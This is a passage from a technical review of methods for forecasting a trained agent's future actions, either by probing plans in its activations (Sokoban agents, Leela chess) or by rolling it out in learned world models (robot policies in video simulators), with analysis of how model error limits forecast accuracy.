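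To test for causation, they changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, then copied activations from the network's run on the changed board into its run on the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations on the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. In the same layer, copying those on the most sensitive of the 61 squares with no obvious role in the puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

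They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Leela therefore uses the later move to choose the current one, at least in these puzzles. The puzzle selection favours sharp tactics with a single best line, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. In quieter positions, the network may rely on rules of thumb, in which case its activations would contain no future move to read.

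Two later papers study the same network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network considers several possible lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead, but that how far ahead depends strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead breaks down there or works normally and gets overridden. It concludes that learned priors override look-ahead. A forecaster who reads a winning line from the activations may therefore still be wrong about what the network will play.

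### Foraging agents and language models

The evidence from less tidy settings is weaker. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and food runs out where it has eaten. The main agents were also trained to output their position relative to where they started.

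The researchers recorded the 512 numbers in the agent's memory and used ridge regression, a linear method, to predict how far and in which direction the agent would have moved some steps later. They fitted it on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the rest. For up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, its predictions beat a baseline built from the agent's average displacement. A later summary with the same title, by Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), describes the accuracy as high, but the paper reports only that it was above chance. Both present the result as evidence that the agent plans far ahead.

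A linear decoder could beat the average displacement just by reading the agent's current position. An agent near the eastern edge of the map, for example, will probably be further west 50 steps later, whatever it has planned. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the position objective, the decoder no longer beat the baseline, as one would expect if it had been relying on current position. A fairer baseline would use the agent's position and recent direction of travel. The main results also include no edits to the memory, so they don't show that the agent uses the information the decoder extracts.

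Language models are unusual because the text a model writes becomes its own next input. If no outside input arrives, a forecaster who knows the next token (a word or part of one) also knows the next state. Pal and colleagues (2023) could decode later tokens to some extent from a model's activations at earlier positions but, as Jenner and colleagues point out, did not focus on whether the model uses that information to choose the current token. Some of that information may reflect common phrases such as "the United States of", where the next word can be guessed without planning.

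Properties of a whole answer can also be partly decoded from activations. The forecasters that began as copies of a reasoning model could still partly predict how consistent it was across reruns when only a new output layer was trained, which makes them close to probes. This result also shows only that the information can be decoded, since the experiment didn't test whether the model uses it.

### Do stored plans explain the forecasting gain?

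Readable plans very likely explain part of why a DRC agent's hidden activations help predict its actions. The agent can represent its coming pushes in a form that a linear probe can read, and its behaviour changes when researchers edit that representation. The main doubt is about training time, because Chung and colleagues stopped training the agents in their forecasting study at 25 million transitions, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit from extra thinking time emerged within the first 70 million steps. Bush and colleagues tested their agent after every million transitions up to 50 million, and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time once its plan was sufficiently readable. The agents in the forecasting study were probably partway through this development.

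The plan was easy to read with a probe but gave the predictor only a moderate gain, perhaps because the two learn differently. A probe uses the same weights on every square, so 50,000 boards with 64 playable squares give it 3.2 million labelled examples, although many are nearly identical. The predictor got only one five-move target per board, and it had to learn both where the plan was in the activations and how to turn a map of arrows into a sequence of moves. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the predictor a trained probe's output instead of the raw activations. If its accuracy then rose well above its accuracy with raw activations, the moderate gain would have been due to the difficulty of decoding the plan.

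It is unclear whether IMPALA computes its future actions. The ResNet and Leela show that a network without memory can compute future moves, but both are probably far stronger players than a briefly trained IMPALA agent. Better features would still be enough to explain IMPALA's gain.

### When the agent changes its plan

DRC keeps working on its plan after a probe has read it. Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over these rounds, the plan that the probe read increasingly matched the agent's later behaviour. In individual levels, they saw the agent drop a route that turned out to be blocked, or reassign a box to a different target. A forecast from the first reading would have been wrong in these cases, even though the probe had read the activations correctly.

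The agent also makes moves that aren't part of any plan for the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a loop back to the same square without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most loops start within the first five steps of a level. When a loop begins, the agent's plan is unusually poor, with an F1 of 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without a loop. The plan then improves faster during the loop than at other times. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops, so it evidently loops to gain time to plan.

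Pacing is a serious problem for a five-step forecast, because the probe may be right about every box and still give no information about the next five moves. A probe trained to detect pacing reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering "yes". A forecaster with a copy of the network could try showing it the same board several more times and reading the plan once it settles. In an experiment that replaced loops with waiting steps of the same length, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels, so the extra showings might often work when the agent is about to pace. At other times, the extra computation could lead the copy to a plan that the real agent never reaches.

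The probe's labels don't fully capture some plans. If the agent is going to push one box right across a square and later push another down across it, the box-direction label covers only the first push. Taufeeque and colleagues found that DRC stores the second push in separate long-term channels, then moves it into the short-term channels when the first push is over. A forecaster who wants the whole sequence would have to probe for later pushes separately.

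Standard Sokoban is a favourable setting for reading future actions from activations. Nothing in the puzzle is hidden or random, so the agent revises its plan only because it has thought further. A delivery robot may also revise its plan because it has seen something new. While it is in a corridor, its activations could contain a complete route through the junction ahead, but that route would still be wrong if a door along it turned out to be closed.

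## Simulating the agent in a learned world model

A plan read from an agent's activations can go out of date. A forecaster who can run the policy can instead let a copy of the agent continue acting in a learned world model and record what it does. The copy encounters simulated doors and revises its plan whenever the real agent would.

### The algorithm

To forecast the next $L$ actions from the current state $s_0$ and action $a_0$, the forecaster follows these steps:

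1. Copy the current state and, if the agent has memory, the contents of that memory.
2. Give the state and action to the world model, which returns a next state. If the model gives probabilities, draw one state at random according to them.
3. Give the new state to the policy and record the action it chooses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new state and action until there are $L$ recorded actions.
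5. Go back to the copy and do it all again with fresh random draws, for $N$ rollouts in total.

The forecast probability of an action sequence $y$ is the share of rollouts that produced it,

$$\hat P_N(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[y^{(i)}=y\big],$$

where $y^{(i)}$ is the sequence from rollout $i$ and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For an event forecast, the forecaster counts the rollouts in which the event happened at least once. The same rollouts can answer questions that nobody had thought of when the simulation ran, as long as the predicted states show the event.

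If the world model is perfect, these shares converge on the true probabilities as the number of rollouts grows. The model then draws states, and the policy draws actions, with the same probabilities as in reality, so every path of states and actions is as likely in a rollout as in the real environment. Counting rollouts by their actions alone adds up the probabilities of all the state paths that go with those actions, which is the sum that defines the action forecast. Each rollout's actions are therefore a random draw from the distribution the forecaster wants, and the shares converge by the law of large numbers. The forecaster doesn't have to list every state path. With 50 possible next states at each of five steps, there are over 300 million of them, but the rollouts mostly follow the likely ones.

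Rollouts also have to start from the right distribution of states. An observer who can't see whether the delivery robot's door is open has to sample the door's position at the start of each rollout, with a 70% chance that it is open. If every rollout started with the door open, the simulated robot would always turn left, even if the model were accurate in every other way.

### How many rollouts are enough

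If the true probability of a sequence or event is $p$, its share among $N$ independent rollouts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For the robot's left turn, $p$ is 0.7, so 100 rollouts give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and the estimate will usually fall between 61% and 79%. With 10,000 rollouts, the standard error is about half a point. The same formula applies to estimates from recorded days, but recording 10,000 days would take 27 years.

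Rare events need many more rollouts. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 rollouts. If an event never occurs in $N$ rollouts, the forecaster can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about $3/N$. Showing that an accident's probability is below one in a million would therefore take about three million rollouts without the accident, and a world model accurate enough for those rollouts to count as evidence.

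Extra rollouts reduce only the sampling error. If the simulated door is open 90% of the time, the forecast settles on 90%.

### Using the rollouts

A forecaster who has to name one sequence will be right more often by running several rollouts and choosing the most common result. A single rollout from a perfect model varies as much as the agent does, so for the delivery robot it is right only 58% of the time. The majority of 11 rollouts is "left" in 92% of cases and is right 67% of the time, close to the ceiling of 70%. The relative difference is larger for long sequences. When the robot passes five independent doors, a single rollout matches all five turns 7% of the time, whereas forecasting five left turns is right 17% of the time.

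The alternative is to give the rollout to a trained predictor as an extra input. The observer runs a rollout from each state in the recorded behaviour and trains the predictor to output what the agent actually did next. The predictor can then learn to correct errors in the simulation. Suppose the world model moves the robot slightly too fast, so that it always reaches the junction one step early. Using the rollout as the forecast would put the turn one step too early every time, but a trained predictor could learn to shift it one step later.

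This correction requires recordings of the agent, must be retrained for each new event, and works only while the world model's errors stay the same. The predictor also can't recover information missing from both the rollout and its other inputs.

### What the simulation needs

The world model has to produce whatever the policy takes as input. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a policy as a rule that turns a history of observations and actions, together with a task, into the next action. A simulation therefore has to supply each new observation in the form the agent's sensors would deliver. A model that predicts only rewards and values is enough for MuZero's search, but it can't generate the board observations that DRC needs. Some agents, such as Dreamer, take a world model's abstract states as input instead of raw images, so an abstract model is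 enough for them. Chung and colleagues (2024) named a self-driving car's camera images as a case where the method might not be suitable, because such images are hard to predict.

The forecaster must also be able to run the policy, but doesn't have to understand it. A sealed program that accepts observations and returns actions is enough, provided the forecaster can also set its memory. Other drivers can't use this method to predict a self-driving car, because they see it only from outside. For live warnings, the simulation must also finish before the predicted actions happen.

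An agent that plans before each move is harder to simulate. Suppose it looks $L$ steps ahead whenever it acts, and the forecast also covers $L$ steps. To simulate the agent's choice of the last action, the model has to predict $L$ steps ahead and then support a search that goes $L$ steps further. The model therefore has to stay accurate for about $2L$ steps, or ten for a five-step forecast. The simulation also has to repeat the whole search at every step, which for MuZero would mean 100 more simulations per move.

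### Sokoban with an accurate model

Chung and colleagues tested the method on DRC and IMPALA. They left out MuZero and Thinker because of the $2L$ requirement and because those agents' plans already contain rollouts. For each agent, they unrolled the world model for five steps with the fixed policy choosing the actions. The predictor received this rollout along with the current board and action.

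The predictors given rollouts were very accurate, more so than those given MuZero's or Thinker's plans. Exact-sequence accuracy with MuZero's plan was 87%. The rollouts also led to excellent forecasts of whether the agent would step on the blue tile. DRC's and IMPALA's inner states had not improved those forecasts. A rollout contains predicted boards, which can show the simulated agent standing on the tile.

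Each forecast needed only one rollout because the world model, the agents and the game were all deterministic. Repeated rollouts would have followed the same path, and that path could be the right one. The world model was close enough to the real game that it usually was. Its predicted boards were accurate apart from a slight blur.

A rollout can predict an agent's actions better than the agent's current plan can, because it includes later changes to that plan. MuZero's preferred path comes from a single search, whereas a simulation of DRC runs the full network on every new board, carrying over its memory from the previous step. If DRC is about to pace in a circle to gain time, an accurate simulation will show the pacing, even though DRC's plan for the boxes doesn't.

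The comparison still slightly overstates the case for rollouts, because it tests the two methods on different pairs of agents, and DRC or IMPALA may be easier to forecast than MuZero. Comparing the methods on the same agent avoids this problem and also favours the rollouts, since DRC's and IMPALA's inner states helped much less than the planners' plans did.

The world models also had more data. The researchers trained each one alongside its agent, over the agent's 25 million transitions, whereas the predictor without a rollout learned from at most 50,000. This is partly a real advantage of the method, because a world model can learn from all of the agent's transitions. Those from early in training are poor examples of how the finished agent acts, but they show how boxes and walls behave just as well as later ones do.

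The published accuracies measure the trained predictors, so they don't show how often the raw rollout was already right. With a nearly perfect world model and a deterministic agent, the predictor probably did little more than copy the rollout's five actions.

### Robot policies in video world models

Robotics researchers now run the same loop with camera images, mostly to compare policies before trying them on real robots. The policies take images and a written instruction and output arm movements. The world model is a video generator that generates the next images from the previous ones and those movements.

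*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes the procedure later called WorldGym. Each rollout starts from an initial image of the scene and alternates between the policy and the video generator. At the end, a vision-language model judges from the generated video whether the robot completed the task. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which uses WorldGym to test policies, runs each rollout for up to 40 steps and takes the majority of five such judgements. Averaging the results over many starting scenes gives an event forecast of how often the policy will succeed.

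*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) applied this procedure to three policies (OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X) on 17 tasks from Bridge, a collection of robot manipulation videos. With the paper's standard world model, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates across policies and tasks was 0.51. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of rates lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

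Like most video generators, that model predicts compressed versions of the images, called latents, which a decoder turns back into images. Scardecchia and Yang changed the compression so that each latent would be easier to predict from the one before. Two versions of this change raised the correlation to 0.57 and 0.62. These gains are small given standard errors between 0.07 and 0.10. The researchers also trained each world model only once for this test, and a model with the original compression also scored 0.57. A correlation of 0.62 means the simulated rates account for only about 38% of the variation in the real ones.

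The change mattered much more when the video had to be generated with little computation. The generator starts each new frame as noise and cleans it up in a number of steps, normally ten in this study. With only two steps, the three models without the predictable latents fell to between 0.15 and 0.21, while the two with them scored 0.51 and 0.67. This matters for forecasting a robot while it is running, since a faster simulation is more likely to finish before the robot moves.

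Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) ran a larger test on hardware in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a robot with two arms. The robot's policy reads four cameras, so they trained Veo to generate all four views together in one tiled image. They tested eight versions of the policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The simulation ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

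The team then edited the starting images to see how the best of these policies would perform with a new background, small or large distracting objects, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. The simulation correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success most and distractors least. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, although it was calculated from only a handful of conditions.

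The Gemini team also measured how badly the simulation misordered these conditions. For each condition, the measure looks at the others that the simulation ranked on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real gap in success rate, or 0 if there are none. The score is the average of these gaps, so a perfect order scores 0. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the simulation predicts 50%, 20% and 30%. It has swapped the last two, whose real success rates differ by 10 points, so the score is $(0+0.10+0.10)/3=0.07$. The Gemini team's simulation scored 0.06. A simulation can get a good score even if its predicted success rates are all wrong by 20 to 40 points, as they are in this example.

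Some of the team's rollouts forecast specific accidents. In one, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and the simulated gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. When the team rebuilt the scenes with props, the real robot did the same. These examples show that a rollout can reveal an accident before it happens, but not how many accidents the simulation missed or invented, which someone relying on it for warnings would need to know.

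Other studies report much higher correlations than Scardecchia and Yang. The final version of *WorldGym* reports a high correlation between simulated and real success, and a summary on the website Paper Notes puts it at 0.78. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between the simulated scores of eight policies and their real-world results on the RoboArena leaderboard. Averaging may explain part of the difference. The 0.989 is based on one overall score per policy, each averaged over more than 500 rollouts on average, so errors on single tasks largely cancel. Scardecchia and Yang compared success rates task by task, so these errors remained. Their lower correlation may therefore be a better guide to how well a simulation forecasts a particular situation.

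*GigaWorld-1* (2026) tested seven world models on eight manipulation tasks, with over 324,000 rollouts. It found that a world model's reliability for evaluating policies depends on, among other things, its training data, its memory and how it represents actions.

### Why ranking policies is easier than forecasting actions

A simulation can rank policies correctly while making many mistakes about individual runs. Suppose policy A succeeds in 70% of runs and policy B in 50%, and the simulation shows the wrong outcome in 20% of runs whichever policy is acting. A's simulated success rate is $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=62\%$ and B's is 50%, so A still ranks higher. But a forecast of a single run based on a single rollout would be wrong 20% of the time, and that figure counts only errors about success or failure, not errors about the actions taken.

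Ranking the policies takes more rollouts because of the mistakes. With 80 rollouts per policy, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 8 percentage points. That is usually small enough to detect the 20-point gap an error-free simulation would produce, but this simulation produces a gap of 12 points. Detecting that gap as reliably would take about 235 rollouts per policy.

A bias that affects every policy equally also leaves their ranking unchanged. In Quevedo and colleagues' tests on videos of a real robot, the vision-language model used as a judge recognised only 81% of successful runs but rarely mistook a failure for a success. This lowers every policy's success rate by about a fifth, so a better policy still ranks higher. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, a study of the company's own video model, tests rankings rather than absolute success rates, which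 it describes as work in progress.

An action forecast also has to get the agent's route right, whereas any route that completes the task counts as a success. The Gemini policy issues 50 movement commands per second, each a set of continuous values, so no rollout will exactly reproduce the 400 commands in an eight-second run. A forecaster would have to predict something less exact, such as the position of the gripper to within a few centimetres. A ranking is also easier to get right by chance. A guess about which of two policies is better will be right half the time, while a guess at five Sokoban moves will almost never be right.

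But even a ranking can fail when the simulation's errors differ between policies. Quevedo and colleagues ran the OpenVLA policy in their world model and in LIBERO, a conventional simulator, which they used as the ground truth. They then added random noise to the policy's actions, which ruined its performance.

| Policy | Tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Spatial | 91% | 69% |
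| Unmodified | Object | 72% | 56% |
| Unmodified | Goal | 56% | 28% |
| Unmodified | Long | 47% | 16% |
| Least noise | All | 9% | 50% |
| More noise | All | 6% | 28% |
| Most noise | All | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues note that the world model kept the order of the four task sets and of the three noisy policies. The second result is weak because the true rates of 9% and 6% are within each other's error. The order does not hold when the unmodified policy is compared with the noisy ones. Averaged over the four task sets, the unmodified policy succeeded 67% of the time in LIBERO but 42% in the world model, where it ranked below a noisy version that almost always failed in LIBERO. The noisy policy's simulated rate has a standard error of 15 points, so the reversal could be chance, but a true gap of almost 60 points had still disappeared. The world model had learned partly from the unmodified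 policy's runs, and it tended to show success when given actions unlike those in its training data.

A simulation can get an agent's overall success rate right and still make poor forecasts, because it can place the successes in the wrong scenes. The Gemini team ran the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction in the simulation and on the robot, so they could count in how many of them the outcomes agreed. That count would be a better guide to forecasting than a correlation between averages.

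## How model error limits the forecast

Each step of a rollout starts from the state that the world model predicted one step earlier, so an early error carries over into later steps. The simulated agent may then respond to a situation that the real agent never meets. The survey *World Models* lists these compounding errors among the field's persistent problems. Their effect on a forecast depends on the size of the error at each step, the number of steps, and how strongly the agent reacts to small differences.

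### Errors between distinct states

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a real door is open with probability 0.7 and the simulated door with probability 0.6, the distance is 0.1. Two distributions with no outcome in common have a distance of 1.

Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within distance $e$ of the true one. Then the distance $d_L$ between the forecast distribution over $L$ actions and the true distribution satisfies

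$$d_L\;\le\;1-(1-e)^L.$$

To see why, we can run the real environment and the simulation side by side from the same state. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) states the standard fact that the proof needs, which is that one can draw from two distributions at distance $e$ so that the draws agree with probability $1-e$. While the two runs are in the same state, the policy takes the same action in both, as long as we give it the same random numbers if it chooses at random. Each step therefore keeps the runs identical with probability at least $1-e$, and $L$ steps keep them identical with probability at least $(1-e)^L$. The forecast can differ from the truth only if the runs diverge.

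With $e=0.02$, the limit is about 10% at 5 steps and 64% at 50 steps. The limit also applies to event forecasts, because identical runs contain the same events.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the same limit for the distribution of states at a given step. They show that each step preserves at least a fraction $1-e$ of the overlap between the real and simulated distributions. Older proofs instead add $e$ at every step. At 2% per step, their bound reaches 100% after 50 steps and 200% after 100, although total variation cannot exceed 100%. (Lobel and Parr sum absolute differences, which gives twice the total variation.)

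How much a model error harms a forecast depends on what is being forecast. Suppose a real robot always drives forward, but its world model gives it a 2% chance per step of stalling for good. Over 50 steps, 64% of the rollouts will contain a stall, so a forecaster who goes by the majority of rollouts will wrongly predict a stall every time. But the stalls are spread over 50 different steps, so the most common single sequence is still 50 moves forward, at 36% of rollouts. A forecaster who predicts that sequence will always be right about the robot's actions.

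The formula requires $e$ to hold in every state the runs can reach, but developers usually measure an average error on recorded data. If the average is 2% at each step, a different 2% of runs could go wrong each time, so that every run has gone wrong once after 50 steps. When $e is an average over the states the real agent visits, the upper bound on the share of runs that go wrong is therefore $Le$. This bound is almost the same as the formula's result at five steps, but at 50 steps it is 100% instead of 64%.

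A forecaster who has to name one sequence would choose the model's most likely one, $\hat y$. Write $y^*$ for the sequence that is really most likely, $P$ for the true probabilities and $\hat P$ for the model's. The loss in accuracy is

$$P(y^*)-P(\hat y)=\big[P(y^*)-\hat P(y^*)\big]+\big[\hat P(y^*)-\hat P(\hat y)\big]+\big[\hat P(\hat y)-P(\hat y)\big].$$

The first and last brackets are each at most $d_L$. The middle one is never positive, because the model assigns $\hat y$ at least as much probability as $y^*$. The forecaster therefore falls at most $2d_L$ below the predictability ceiling. Lobel and Parr use the same argument to show that an agent that picks its policy in an imperfect model loses at most twice the error in the model's value estimates.

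With $e=0.02$, a five-step forecast is at most 19 percentage points below the ceiling. From 35 steps on, $2d_L$ exceeds 100%, so the bound no longer limits how far the forecast can fall below the ceiling.

### The robot and the wrong door

The delivery robot turns left when a door is open, and the door is open on 70% of days. The best possible accuracy is 70%. The table shows how a forecaster would do with four different models of the door.

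| Modelled chance that the door is open | Forecast turn | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (correct) | Left | 70% | 0.88 |
| 60% | Left | 70% | 0.91 |
| 90% | Left | 70% | 1.10 |
| 40% | Right | 30% | 1.15 |

The log loss for the 60% model is $-0.7\log_2 0.6-0.3\log_2 0.4=0.91$ bits. The model is wrong about the door, but "left" is still its more likely turn, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. The 90% model is twice as far from the truth, and a forecaster who measured only accuracy wouldn't notice that error either. However, its log loss is higher than the 1 bit that comes from giving each turn a 50% chance.

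The 40% model predicts the wrong turn and is right on only 30% of days. As the model gets worse, accuracy stays at 70% until the modelled chance falls below one half, then drops by 40 points at once. A model that puts the chance at 49% is at distance 0.21 from the truth, so the general limit allows a loss of up to 42 points, and the actual loss is 40.

When the robot passes five independent doors, the 60% model still forecasts five left turns and is right 17% of the time, as often as a perfect model. The 40% model forecasts five right turns and is right 0.2% of the time. For the 60% model, the formula allows a distance of $1-0.9^5=41\%$ over the five turns, but the actual distance is 19%. The formula assumes that no later error brings a simulated run back into line with reality. Here, one closed door too many at a rollout's second junction can make up for one too few at the fourth, at least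 in the overall frequencies.

### Errors in continuous states

Total variation is of little use when states are positions or camera images, because predictions are never exactly right. Suppose the environment moves an object 10 cm to the left or right at random, and the model predicts 10.1 cm. The two distributions have no outcome in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the same as if the model had put the object in another building. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) give a similar example in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and recommend the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the average distance one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other, which is 0.1 cm in this example.

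For a deterministic environment, let $e$ now be the largest distance between the next state that the model predicts and the real one, when both start from the same state and action. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which one step of the environment and policy together can stretch the gap between two nearby states. If the simulation is off by $\delta_{k-1}$ after $k-1$ steps, the next step stretches that gap to at most $K\delta_{k-1}$ and adds a new error of at most $e$:

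$$\delta_k\le K\delta_{k-1}+e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_k\le e\,(1+K+\cdots+K^{k-1})=e\,\frac{K^k-1}{K-1}.$$

When $K=1$, the sum is simply $ke$. When $K$ is below 1, the error never exceeds $e/(1-K)$, however long the rollout.

Asadi and colleagues prove this limit for a fixed sequence of actions and show that it is exact when the model is deterministic and linear. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) does the same for predictions in a learned state space. In an action forecast, however, the policy reacts to the predicted states, so $K$ must also include the policy's sensitivity to the state. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026), an analysis of policies that imitate an expert, uses separate constants for how strongly the dynamics respond to the state ($L_s$) and to the action ($L_a$), and for how strongly the expert's action responds to the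 state ($L_\pi$). Together they give $K\le L_s+L_aL_\pi$. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds the error in predicted reward, and in its bound the policy's sensitivity also multiplies the effect of model error.

The true $K$ can be much smaller than this combination. Suppose a robot steers toward the centre line of a corridor and halves its distance from the line at every step. A gap between the simulated and real positions also halves at every step, so $K=0.5$. But the position carries over fully from one step to the next ($L_s=1$), and the steering adds half of the deviation ($L_\pi=0.5$, with $L_a=1$), so the three constants give only $K\le1.5$. They don't show that the steering opposes the deviation. With an error of 1 cm per step, the limits are:

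| $K$ | After 5 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 1.0 | 5 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.2 | 7.4 cm | 455 m |
| 1.5 | 13 cm | 12,750 km |

The last figure is about the diameter of the Earth. As a statement about a robot in a corridor it is true but useless.

Other policies increase sensitivity to small differences in the starting state. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined trained agents in simulated movement tasks. With no actions applied, small differences didn't grow, but under some of the trained policies, runs that began only 0.0001 units apart ended far from each other. A forecaster simulating one of these agents would have trouble even with an excellent model, because the agent's actions would magnify the model's small errors.

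Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, measured how much learned models stretch the difference between two starting states over 20 steps. In models of two simple balancing tasks, the 95th percentile of the stretching factor was about 2.5 for a pendulum and 3.0 for a pole on a cart. A factor of 3 over 20 steps is about 1.06 per step. With $K=1.06$, the limit on the error after 20 steps is about 37 times the one-step error, compared with 20 times if nothing stretched. Both members of each pair received the same random actions, so these measurements leave out whatever a policy's reactions would add.

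### When a small error changes the action

If a policy always takes its highest-scoring action, a tiny error in the predicted state can change the action completely. Suppose a robot goes left around an obstacle if the gap there is at least 2 metres wide and right otherwise. The real gap is 2.001 metres, but the world model predicts 1.999, so the simulated robot goes right while the real one goes left. One step later they are on opposite sides of the obstacle, and the rest of the forecast follows a path the real robot didn't take. At such a boundary $L_\pi$ is infinite, so the continuous limit doesn't apply.

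Away from boundaries, the same kind of policy makes small errors harmless. Let $m$ be the difference between the scores of the agent's two best actions in the real state, and suppose that a change of one unit in the state changes the difference between any two scores by at most $G$. The simulated agent then makes the same choice as long as

$$\delta_k<\frac{m}{G}.$$

If the gap were 3 metres wide, a 2-millimetre error would change nothing. A rollout of five actions is right as long as the state error is too small to change any of the five choices. A forecaster can check the action scores during the rollout and treat the forecast as less reliable if the top two actions score almost equally at any step. Such close calls are probably common in Sokoban, because an agent can often make the same two moves in either order.

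The discrete and continuous formulas both describe worst cases. They assume that the model makes its largest error at every step, that all the errors push in the same direction, and that the environment amplifies each one as much as possible. They also don't account for whether an error affects the policy's choice of action. If an agent doesn't look at the colour of passing cars, a model can predict that colour badly without affecting the forecast of the agent's actions.

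Song and Cai (2026) show in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* that actual errors can be far below these limits. Their models predict the state of a network of connected parts, such as software tools that call each other. They derived a limit of the form $e(K^k-1)/(K-1)$ and estimated $K$ for seven kinds of network, getting values from 8.7 to 225. Errors growing at those rates would have become enormous within a few steps, but the typical error hardly changed between steps 4 and 32.

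But 5 of the 21 runs in the same comparison diverged. All three runs on one kind of network, with an estimated $K$ of 24, diverged, while none of the runs on the kind with an estimated $K$ of 225 did. In this experiment, the estimated limit was a poor guide to which runs would diverge.

### Three damaged simulations of Sokoban

With an accurate world model, rollouts gave better forecasts than MuZero's or Thinker's plans. Chung and colleagues conjectured that plans would usually be better than rollouts unless the model closely matched the environment, so they repeated the experiment in three settings where the model was worse. In the small-model setting, they cut the world model from 128 channels to 32, which leaves a typical convolutional layer with about a sixteenth of its weights. The other two settings used the random versions of the game. In one version, 25% of moves fail, and in the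 other, the character may appear one step from its true position.

The failures are visible in the boards that these models predict. In the two random settings, some error is unavoidable because the world model is deterministic and returns only one board, which can't show both possible results of a move that fails 25% of the time. If training penalises squared differences between pixels, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is a mixture, with a strong image of the character on the new square and a faint one on the old square. The next step of the rollout then starts from a board that could never occur in the game.

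Chung and colleagues plot and describe the changes in accuracy and F1 but give no exact figures. Predictors that used plans were more robust than those that used rollouts when forecasting actions, but the results for events were mixed. In their slides, they say the inner-state approach is generally more robust, but in the paper they limit this claim to actions.

The explanation in Chung and colleagues' slides is that planning agents can adapt to an inaccurate model, while the other agents have never had to. MuZero and Thinker use the world model throughout training, so they learn to act despite its errors. DRC and IMPALA learn only from real boards. Their training never covered a board with one and a quarter characters on it, so when a rollout shows them one, their response may bear little relation to what they would do in the game.

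A plan also has an advantage that doesn't depend on adaptation, because the agent uses it to decide what to do. Suppose MuZero's model wrongly shows a blocked corridor as open. MuZero will plan a route through the corridor and head toward it, so the plan will correctly predict its moves at least until it gets close enough for its next searches to find the mistake. A separate simulation of DRC with the same fault lacks this advantage, because DRC doesn't use that model and may go a different way.

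This advantage is smaller for events. A plan helps predict the blue-tile event mainly through its predicted boards, and in the damaged settings both plans and rollouts contain faulty boards. That would explain why plans no longer clearly outperformed rollouts.

F1 is also hard to compare between these settings. When 25% of moves fail, the agent averages 3.75 moves in five steps instead of 5, so it probably reaches the blue tile less often. That can lower F1 even if the predictor is just as good.

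### Does the comparison show that plans are more robust?

The comparison has several weaknesses. The first is that the predictability ceiling is lower in the two random settings. When 25% of moves fail, the ceiling is only 24% on a path that turns at every step. A deterministic model that always predicts a successful move reaches this ceiling, so its error does not reduce accuracy on this path. Yet over five steps its forecast is at distance $1-0.75^5=76\%$ from the truth, the maximum the formula allows.

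A lower ceiling on accuracy also lowers the more accurate method's score by more. Suppose rollouts gave 95% accuracy in the original game, MuZero's plan gave 87%, and the ceiling falls to 80% for all agents. The rollout method would lose at least 15 points and the plan at least 7, even if both used the available information perfectly. The plan would seem more robust only because it started lower. A method that loses more accuracy can still be the more accurate one afterwards.

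The small-model setting avoids these problems for DRC and IMPALA, but not for MuZero and Thinker, which use the world model to choose actions. Shrinking the model changes their policies as well as their plans, and a weaker planner may be easier or harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to plan quality.

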